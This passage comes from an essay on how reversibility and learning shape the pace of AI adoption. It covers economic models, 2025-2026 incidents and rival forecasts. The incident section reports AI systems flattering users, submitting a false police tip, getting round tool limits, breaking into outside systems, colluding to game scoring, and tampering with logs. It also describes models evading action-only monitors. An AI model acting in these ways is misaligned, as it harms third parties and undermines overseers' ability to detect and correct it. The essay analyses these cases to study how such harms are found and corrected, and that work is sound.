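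This result holds only after about the first 22 years. Until then, the faster AI should spread more widely because its advantage over the old technology builds up sooner. After that, the risk of being stuck with it matters more. The example also depends on a discount rate barely above AI's growth rate. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the last sectors would switch in about year 36 with the slower AI and year 32 with the faster one, so faster growth would no longer delay full adoption.

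It also fails where damage is small. If a sector produces more with AI than AI destroys, even after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The planner should still begin gradually in such sectors. But any chance of large damage means she should wait longer, even when the expected damage is small.

### How much reversibility matters in this model

Nearly all the delay comes from irreversibility. If no sector could be stuck, the planner would switch the whole economy as soon as AI was any better than the old technology, whatever the chance of disaster, because she could freely switch back. If 5 percent of sectors were stuck instead of 50 percent, the last sectors would switch to the slower AI in about year 15 instead of year 43. An advocate of caution and a dynamist who disagreed only about which percentage was right would therefore choose dates for completing the switch that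 were almost three decades apart.

They could also agree that half of all sectors would be stuck but differ on the chance of disaster. Someone whose initial estimate was 10 percent instead of 20 percent would want the last sectors to switch in about year 32. That 11-year gap is smaller than the one produced by disagreeing about reversibility, but it is still substantial.

Private firms adopt AI too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a sector would do damage worth five times its output to society, but its own firm would bear only about 2.2 times. Firms in the most dangerous sectors would then switch to the slower AI around year 31, 12 years earlier than would be best for society. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media companies,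 which would therefore be among the first to adopt AI. A tax on each sector could correct this if regulators knew enough about the damage in each. If they didn't, they could at least bar the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date and leave the others free to use it.

These results depend on the model's assumption that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses AI or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might teach people more, or might itself raise the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

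### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in a January draft of his paper, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, which needs real use. His own model has two periods, and the planner chooses a rate of adoption *x* in each, from 0 (nobody uses AI) to 1 (full adoption). The other quantities are

- *b*, the benefit from one unit of adoption in one period;
- *d*, the damage from one unit of adoption if AI is harmful, where *d* is larger than *b*;
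- μ, the prior probability that AI is harmful;
- δ, the discount factor, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period.

In an example with *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9, if nobody can learn anything, each unit of adoption is worth *b* − μ*d* on average. The planner should therefore adopt fully when μ is below 1/3 and not at all when it is above. Gans calls planners with μ below 1/3 optimistic and those with μ above 1/3 pessimistic.

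Now suppose that people learn by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption is certain to reveal the truth. If adoption is also reversible, the planner can drop a harmful AI in the second period and keep a safe one. Adopting fully at the start is then worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.487. Between 0.333 and 0.487, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period but adopts it anyway, because that is the only way to find out whether it is safe. A partial release is never best here, because it leaves the planner less certain than a full release would, and she doesn't need to limit her commitment when she can withdraw completely.

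If adoption is irreversible, whatever the planner adopts in the first period must stay. She can still use what she learns to decide about the rest. Adopting *x* in the first period, and everything else later unless harm appears, is worth

(*x* + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning. It contains *x*, the chance of noticing the harm, multiplied by 1 − *x*, the share of adoption that the warning can still prevent. A tiny release reveals almost nothing, while a full release reveals everything when it is too late to act. The best compromise is

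*x* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*)/(2δμ(*d* − *b*)),

as long as the result is below 1 and the plan is worth more than not adopting at all. In the example, full adoption is best until μ reaches 1/4.8, or about 0.208. Partial adoption is best from there up to about 0.375, where the value of the whole plan falls to zero. At that point the planner would still be adopting about 41 percent, and beyond it she should adopt nothing, because a smaller trial would not reveal enough to pay for itself.

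With learning by doing, reversibility changes the decision only when μ is between about 0.21 and 0.49. Below that range, the planner should adopt fully even if she can never reverse the decision, and above it she should not adopt even if she can.

Several formulas in the January 2024 draft do not follow from its objective functions. The formula for the reversible cutoff has a minus sign where it needs a plus, which raises the cutoff from 0.487 to 0.905. With the higher cutoff, a planner who was 90 percent sure AI was harmful would adopt it everywhere to find out whether it was. The formula for partial adoption gives 77 percent at μ = 0.30 instead of 59 percent, and it ends partial adoption at 0.424 instead of 0.375. These errors do not change the direction of the results, and Gans draws the same general conclusions in the abstract of the published version.

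### Two kinds of learning compared

In Gans's model, lab learning means a laboratory has a fixed chance of detecting harm during the first period, however many people use AI. If that chance is one half, the cutoffs are as follows.

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Full below 0.333 | Full below 0.333 |
| By doing | Full below 0.487 | Full below 0.208, partial from 0.208 to 0.375 |
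| In the lab | Full below 0.333 | Full below 0.256 |

Lab learning doesn't affect first-period adoption when adoption is reversible, because the planner will get the same news whatever she does and can act on it freely. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning gives her a reason to hold back until the results arrive.

Gans also sums up how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with what the planner would choose if she could learn nothing:

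| | She can undo adoption | She cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The entries show which way learning moves the planner, but the effect isn't always large enough to change her decision. For example, when adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to accelerate at any μ, but at μ = 0.10 she would have adopted fully without it, and at μ = 0.60 she should not adopt even with it.

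Learning by doing can make her adopt more slowly than lab learning would. When μ is between 0.208 and 0.256 and adoption is irreversible, she should adopt fully if she relies on the lab but only partly if she learns by doing. At μ = 0.23, learning by doing would lead her to adopt about 87 percent, because a release of that size is very likely to expose any harm while she can still hold back the rest. Waiting for lab results is worth less because the lab misses half of all harms.

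### Agreeing about reversibility and disagreeing about pace

To test the reversibility claim directly, suppose a dynamist and an advocate of caution agree that adoption is fully reversible and that μ is 0.45. The dynamist thinks people learn by doing, so he values adopting now at 1 − 1.35 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.145 and adopts fully. The advocate of caution thinks people learn in the lab, so she sees adopting now as an expected loss of 0.35 with no learning in return. She waits, and adopts in the second period if the lab has found no harm, since that result would lower the chance that AI is harmful to 29 percent.

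They can disagree in the same way about an irreversible step. At μ = 0.30, the dynamist adopts about 59 percent. The advocate of caution adopts nothing, because each unit gives her an expected gain of 0.10 in the first period but an expected loss of 0.27 in the second, when she may be stuck with something the lab has shown to be harmful. In both cases, the two agree about reversibility, the benefits, the damage and the probability of harm.

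This comparison is a little unfair to the claim, because the dynamist and the advocate of caution still disagree about how correctable a mistake would be. Noticing a mistake is one of the four steps of correction, and an advocate of caution who believes only in lab learning thinks that releasing AI to everyone would reveal no more than the lab does. To remove that difference, suppose both accept that real use reveals harm just as the dynamist says, and they differ only on whether the lab can detect it too, which the dynamist denies.

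With a reversible technology and μ = 0.45, the advocate of caution should now wait only if she thinks the lab's chance of detecting harm is above about 57 percent. At 50 percent, she should adopt along with the dynamist. With an irreversible technology and μ = 0.30, she would adopt about 19 percent if she put the chance at 50 percent, and nothing if she put it at 60 percent or more. The two can therefore still disagree under the stricter test, but only if she is more confident than before that labs can detect harm.

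Real positions fit this pattern too. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary for Business & Finance, Gans (2024) expects some of AI's unintended consequences to be hard to reverse. Arguments for a pause usually start from that premise, but he opposes one and wants more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit them. He and the supporters of a pause seem to agree about reversibility and disagree about what people would learn from a pause. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of his work, states that a pause is justified if people can use it to learn about the harms, and that otherwise only someone very worried should want one.

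Which kind of learning applies to AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works for drugs and building materials because they behave the same way after the test. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response. A short trial of generative AI in schools might show that pupils lose motivation, but end before personal tutoring develops. A trial of a social media algorithm might find nothing wrong because the harm appears only once a whole society uses it. But engineers can test whether a model writes working malware before anyone outside the company has access to it. A single answer to whether to adopt AI quickly or slowly is therefore unlikely to be right, even for people who share all of Gans's assumptions.

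Governments can also change the values in these models. Gans suggests investing in ways to limit harm after it appears, such as a library of time-stamped historical records that nobody can alter, so that people could expose later forgeries. He concludes that such measures would slow adoption when it is reversible, because making mistakes less harmful reduces the benefit of learning by doing. But they also reduce the expected damage from adopting. With *b* = 1 and δ = 0.9, as above, that effect is larger, so the reversible cutoff rises from 0.487 to 0.655 if *d* falls from 3 to 2. He would also fund AI designs that the market neglects, to provide alternatives if the dominant design proves harmful. Both proposals make AI more correctable and would allow more people to support a faster pace.

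### Limited releases

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model an option between keeping an AI system in the laboratory and releasing it fully. The developer can run a beta test by releasing the system to a limited number of users, then withdraw it if the results are bad. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a release of roughly this kind, Project Glasswing, which gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people had thought it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society.

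The right size for a test depends on how the value of its results compares with the harm it does. Suppose that, in a population of a million, a test with 10,000 users would be certain to produce useful information, one with 2,500 would have a 50 percent chance, and one with 625 would have a 25 percent chance. If the information's benefit to each member of the population would be 0.5 percent of the harm to each tester, the best test has 625 users. Doubling that ratio quadruples the best size, so a developer who thinks it is 1 percent will want 2,500 users.

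Developers in the model have a higher ratio than the regulator because they bear little of the harm to others and expect that harm to be smaller. Here too, the parties disagree about pace even though both know they can withdraw the system.

Guerreiro and colleagues show why taxes struggle to resolve this. A tax on actual damage doesn't deter a developer who expects none, and a tax that varies with each developer's beliefs gives developers a reason to misreport them. A regulator can instead cap the number of testers, then approve or withdraw the system based on the evidence. This gets her the result she wants without her knowing what the developer believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a dynamist who thought the regulator too pessimistic would have no reason to call the result optimal.

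They give irreversible release little attention in their model. They treat it as a case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator permits a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and otherwise forbids it. This leaves out Gans's finding that a partial release can be worthwhile even when nobody can take it back.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single firm, which can deploy AI now, wait, or pay for a limited pilot. If the firm waits, it keeps the choice open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot lets it learn this while keeping the choice open. The only irreversible part of deployment is the money the firm has spent on it. Managers may therefore have good reason to move carefully even if AI threatens nobody, and their caution is weak evidence about whether society can correct its mistakes.

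### Extinction and rivalry

The most serious omission from both original models is extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman subtract damage from output as if enough production could always make up for it, and their planner is neutral towards risk. They note that the answers in Charles Jones's work on AI and existential risk depend heavily on how much people dislike risk. Gans restricts himself to more ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. He is right to, because his model's reasoning fails for extinction. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and adoption is irreversible, his planner should adopt exactly half of all possible uses of AI, so as to learn whether the danger is real in time to hold back the other half. That cannot work if the danger is that everyone dies, because nobody would be left to hold back the rest. Unlike Nick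 Bostrom's timing model, neither model separately counts the people who die while society waits.

Gans also sets aside the fear that AI will concentrate economic and political power. He doubts that either kind of learning would help much with this, and thinks it requires broader changes to institutions.

A single planner has no competitors, so neither model can describe a race between countries. Gans mentions only a milder problem: if one country can learn from another's experience, each has a reason to let the others go first, and the world experiments too little. A race creates the opposite pressure. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and a failure by either ruins both. A planner who cared about both players would deploy only if the prize was worth more than

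(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π,

where *I* is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that it goes safely and *D* is what ruin costs each player. With *I* = 1, π = 0.9 and *D* = 50, the prize would have to exceed 12.2. A player who counted only its own ruin would drop the 2 from the formula and deploy for anything above 6.7, even before considering that the other might get there first. The planner and the player agree that ruin is permanent and that its probability is 10 percent. They differ because the player ignores half the loss.

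Rivalry also limits how long anyone can wait to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading AI developer and a follower six months behind. If the leader alone pauses to work on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months, whether AI's most rapid period of progress would last 18 months or 36. The figure is partly an assumption, because the model sets the catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. The model still shows why a leader might refuse to wait two years for a laboratory to find a harm, even if it was sure the laboratory would succeed and the harm would be irreversible. Guerreiro and colleagues limit their analysis to one country and refer readers to Lian and Schaab's *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (2026) for how competition between countries affects the incentive to regulate.

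## How AI mistakes were found and corrected in 2025 and 2026

The planners in these models act as soon as they learn of harm. Real companies first have to find the harm, and four incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long that takes. The incidents are not a random sample, because they exclude mistakes that nobody has noticed, but they differ enough to show that correction can stall at different points.

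### A chatbot that flattered its users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent the weekend watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday they knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

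It therefore took about three days to notice the problem and about two to stop it. OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model itself and still had the old version.

OpenAI traced the fault to training. Developers train such a model partly by rewarding the responses they rate highly, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked useful alone had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

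Tests before the release missed this. None of the final checks measured sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. That trial resembled the beta test that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, but it was misleading because OpenAI measured users' approval, which flattery increases. A slower rollout would have reached fewer people, but it would have helped only if someone was checking for sycophancy. Some expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. The failure was therefore partly one of willingness to act on a warning.

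OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its tests and said that behaviour problems can now block a launch. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam without ever reaching them.

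Detecting and reporting the tip took 81 days. In *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, Landymore (2026) describes the police department's anger at not hearing for months. Anthropic found most cases of this kind by reviewing transcripts, the written records of what its models did. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later moved on to milder incidents. That order was sensible, but it delayed the review of minor cases.

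The tip was one of several unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessing data without the required token or fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies involved. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether such behaviour is rare.

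More serious incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions for these tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but the search missed some transcripts. The fourth case happened in January, and staff did not come across it until August, after they had gathered more transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

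Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases as severe. This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare. A reviewer other than Claude would have been better, since a model may overlook the same things when reviewing a transcript as it did when acting.

By October 9 Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For behaviour it recognises, the classifier cuts detection time from months to almost nothing. Rijo reports that the company's new tools blocked every case in its October report, though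 Anthropic already knew about those cases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation communicated on an unauthorised message board. They spent days trying to make the scoring system accept cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's August report.

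Isolating agents from one another works as a safeguard only if they fail independently, like Wildavsky's backups. On a shared message board, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others.

The attack lasted several days, so noticing and stopping it took at least that long in total. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had paused its own testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI also found three more incidents. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of how, on July 19, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code. The behaviour had continued after the week that the investigators examined.

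People were also slow to agree on the cause. OpenAI first reported that the agents had been trying to steal solutions to a test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored them. The two explanations need different fixes, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent trying to study the scoring. METR's conclusion is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

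### Driverless cars in construction zones

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, stopped its cars quickly but struggled to fix them. On April 11 and April 19, 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. The company's safety committee first met on April 20, nine days after the first event, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the committee restricted freeway driving in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways the next day, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026), but it did not decide on a formal recall until June 8.

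The recall covered 3,871 cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, gives two causes. The software could put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it could fail to recognise the construction zone. Neowin noted that Waymo was still working on a remedy when the recall was announced.

The cars later returned to freeways and the problem came back. Three of them entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate incident, a car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On November 11, seven months after the first event, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety"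 (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). By November 30 the company had issued two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

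According to NHTSA's report, Waymo owns every car that might have the fault. This made stopping easy, because Waymo can take its whole fleet off the freeway in a day, while an ordinary carmaker has to reach thousands of owners and persuade them to visit a garage. Owning the cars did not help Waymo's engineers teach them to recognise a closed lane.

Waymo says the incidents behind the November order caused no collisions or injuries. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

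That average isn't enough to decide whether the cars should be on freeways, because it covers all of Waymo's driving. The fault appears in one uncommon situation and endangers road workers, who gain nothing from the safer taxi rides that make the average look good. Short's complaint about fairness applies here. Two people could agree on how many injuries Waymo prevents and how easily it can withdraw its cars, and still disagree about whether road workers should bear the remaining risk.

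### Two readings of the record

To a dynamist, this is roughly how correction should work. The errors were found while they were still small enough for society to handle, and companies responded with new safeguards. Three days of real use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, which is what Gans means by learning by doing. Philadelphia's police website could handle a false tip because it already had a way to deal with spam, an example of Wildavsky's resilience. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Thierer wants society to handle mistakes this way, through lawsuits after the fact. A dynamist could add that Waymo's pause also has victims if its safety record holds on freeways, since some of its passengers will now travel with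 human drivers.

An advocate of caution would look at the same dates and see how long people took to notice the mistakes. Anthropic discovered a seven-month-old break-in while preparing files for an outside evaluator. The false tip did no damage because spam filtering stopped it, but Anthropic had no part in that filtering. At Hugging Face, agents tried to alter the records people would need to find out what had happened, whereas the flattering chatbot and the taxis did nothing to hide their faults.

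The Anthropic and Hugging Face incidents also happened during companies' own work with their models, so a rule that only delayed public release would not have prevented them. Gans's model treats lab learning as a harmless source of information. That assumption fails when an AI system can leave the lab by itself, which gives advocates of caution a reason to want slower development as well as slower release.

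Both readings have weak points. A serious false tip would probably have been noticed much sooner than 81 days, because it would have sent detectives after an innocent person. "Small enough to cope with" describes how the incidents turned out, and a dynamist still has to show that this was more than luck. Waymo's outcome was not all luck, because the company could withdraw every car. The Hugging Face break-in fits the dynamist reading worst, because nobody had planned for agents that cooperated and the behaviour continued after the first attack.

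The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so the problem is not limited to two firms. The agents involved are also becoming more capable. METR (2026) noted in its June progress report that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

### Why the risk was low in 2026

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) bears on whether the next set of mistakes will be as easy to correct. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to align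 the models.

The reason the risk was low determines how long the reassurance will last. Safeguards that kept the risk low might also do so for a somewhat more capable model, but reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that the public version left out, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

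In the other assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and people read it to see what the model is trying to do. Newer models are also better at controlling what this text reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

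In that last experiment the models were following instructions to escape, so it is evidence of what they can do but not much evidence of what they are inclined to do. But a decline in monitoring affects the first step of correction whatever the model's inclinations are. In the earlier example of the faulty bookkeeping system, slow adoption kept the mistake correctable. If customers took 27 days to notice the fault instead of 10, it would reach 1,025 firms, past the limit of 1,000, and the mistake would no longer be correctable even with slow adoption.

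A dynamist can reply that monitoring will improve too, because each incident teaches companies what to look for. Anthropic's classifier supports this, and METR's proposal for logs and independent investigations would help companies learn faster. The two sides then disagree about whether monitoring will improve faster than models' mistakes become harder to notice. The institute's findings suggest that monitoring was behind in at least one important respect at the end of 2026.

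### What small mistakes reveal about large ones

A long record of corrected mistakes is good evidence about further mistakes of the same kind, but it can be nearly worthless as evidence about a kind that has not appeared yet.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous in the sense that some of its mistakes are impossible to correct. If AI is dangerous in this way, let *s* be the chance that any one mistake turns out to be correctable anyway. If it isn't, every mistake is correctable. After *n* mistakes, all of them corrected, the chance that AI is dangerous is

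0.2*s*ⁿ / (0.2*s*ⁿ + 0.8).

If 1 mistake in 100 would be impossible to correct, *s* is 0.99. The chance of danger then falls to about 8 percent after 100 corrected mistakes and to about 1 percent after 300. Four corrected mistakes lower it only to 19.4 percent, so the incidents described here would be weak evidence against danger even on this generous assumption.

Now suppose that mistakes become impossible to correct only above a level of capability that no system has reached. Every mistake below that level can be corrected whether or not AI is dangerous, so *s* is 1 and the chance stays at 20 percent after any number of corrections. The dynamist and the advocate of caution can therefore reason correctly from the same record to different conclusions, because they make different assumptions about where the danger begins.

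Acemoglu and Lensman make the more favourable assumption that a disaster can happen at any time, so each year without one is reassuring. If a disaster could happen only after AI reached a quality that it still lacked in year 30, their planner would have learned nothing from the years without one and should still put the chance at the initial 20 percent.

The record also leaves out mistakes that nobody has found. Until August 2026, a list of Anthropic's known break-ins would have omitted the one from January, so the list's average time to notice a break-in would have been too short. Any such average has the same bias, because the mistakes that take longest to notice are counted last.

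These incidents are not evidence that a disaster is coming, and the harmless end of the false police tip does not prove that AI is safe. It is more useful to ask whether the methods that worked in each case would work on a more capable system. OpenAI could restore an older model because the new one did not resist. Waymo's cars leave the freeway when the company orders them to. Anthropic's reviewers depended on complete and accurate transcripts, which may not always be available, since agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs. Some people who want AI halted go further and argue that humanity will have only one chance with the first system that can overpower it.

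The incidents offer some support for the reversibility claim. People who agree on every date in this record can still disagree about pace, and much of that disagreement is, as the claim predicts, about whether people could correct the mistakes of later, more capable systems. But part of it is about how likely such systems are to cause serious harm at all, and the case of the road workers is about who should bear a risk. Better incident records would help resolve disagreements about whether familiar mistakes can be corrected, but would do much less to resolve the other disagreements.

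The slowest step differed from case to case, as the table shows.

| Incident | What went wrong | Time to notice | Time to stop | What was repaired | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts | About 3 days | About 2 days | OpenAI restored the old version and added tests for sycophancy | Anything users had already done on its advice |
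| False police tip, July 2026 | Claude sent the police an invented tip | 81 days, including the time to report it | A single act; Anthropic had cut web access in its tests by October 9 | Anthropic told the police and built tools to block such acts | The review of other cases was unfinished in October |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Agents cooperated to attack an outside platform during a test | Several days, together with stopping | Related behaviour continued on July 19 | OpenAI paused testing and worked on isolation | Material the agents had already obtained |
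| Waymo on freeways, April to November 2026 | Cars drove into construction zones | 9 days at most | 1 day after the May recurrence | Waymo took its cars off freeways twice | The fault returned after the first repair |

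## What opposing AI forecasters found they disagree about

People's ability to correct the mistakes of much more capable AI depends partly on how soon such AI arrives and how fast it spreads. Two groups have argued about this in public since April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, by the end of 2027. Eleven days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades.

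### AI research that speeds itself up

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast four milestones, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The first is a superhuman coder in early 2027. The second, by the middle of that year, is an AI researcher that can direct teams of such coders and make new discoveries. The third, in late 2027 or early 2028, is a system that surpasses human expertise in building advanced AI and can automate the work. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Each system helps to build the next, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. In a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the fictional company in the story is making progress ten times as fast by mid-2027 as it would without AI.

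A speed-up like that would leave less time to correct faults, even if people worked as quickly as ever. One of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for about seven months in 2026. At ten times the usual speed, a company would do nearly six years' worth of research in that time. By the time anyone found the fault, the system would already have spent a long time helping to design its successors.

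Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also expects people's methods of control to fail against AI far more capable than humans. It thinks people couldn't correct such a system even if it took 30 years to arrive. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group hopes for a world with plenty of chances to learn from mistakes but wants to prepare for one with "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

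### Technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and people's use of the products. Different things limit the speed of each stage. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals slow to trust new models. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

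AI methods themselves are also limited when they have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours, could lose any number of games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars improved through similar trial and error, but this took more than two decades because a bad trial could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limit will apply wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy.

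Because they expect adoption to be slow, they also expect mistakes to be easy to correct. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Engineers can also keep mistakes small by building circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, restricting its access to what the task needs, and designing its actions so that people can undo them.

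Narayanan and Kapoor accept that correction can fail. After a transport accident, people can usually trace the harm to a product, but researchers still dispute what social media algorithms have done to society, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that people might adopt some AI application too quickly for regulators to intervene, although they had seen no example in high-stakes work. They would presumably become more cautious if adoption sped up enough, as the reversibility claim predicts.

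The two groups worry about different kinds of speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come from its deployment, so the speed of development matters little to them. The AI Futures Project worries most about what happens inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as it is ready, without first persuading a hospital to adopt it or a regulator to approve it. The break-ins of 2026 support the AI Futures Project on this point, because they began in companies' own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could call a test with internet access a form of deployment, but then the safeguards they want around deployment would have to start inside the laboratory.

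### How fast people are adopting AI already

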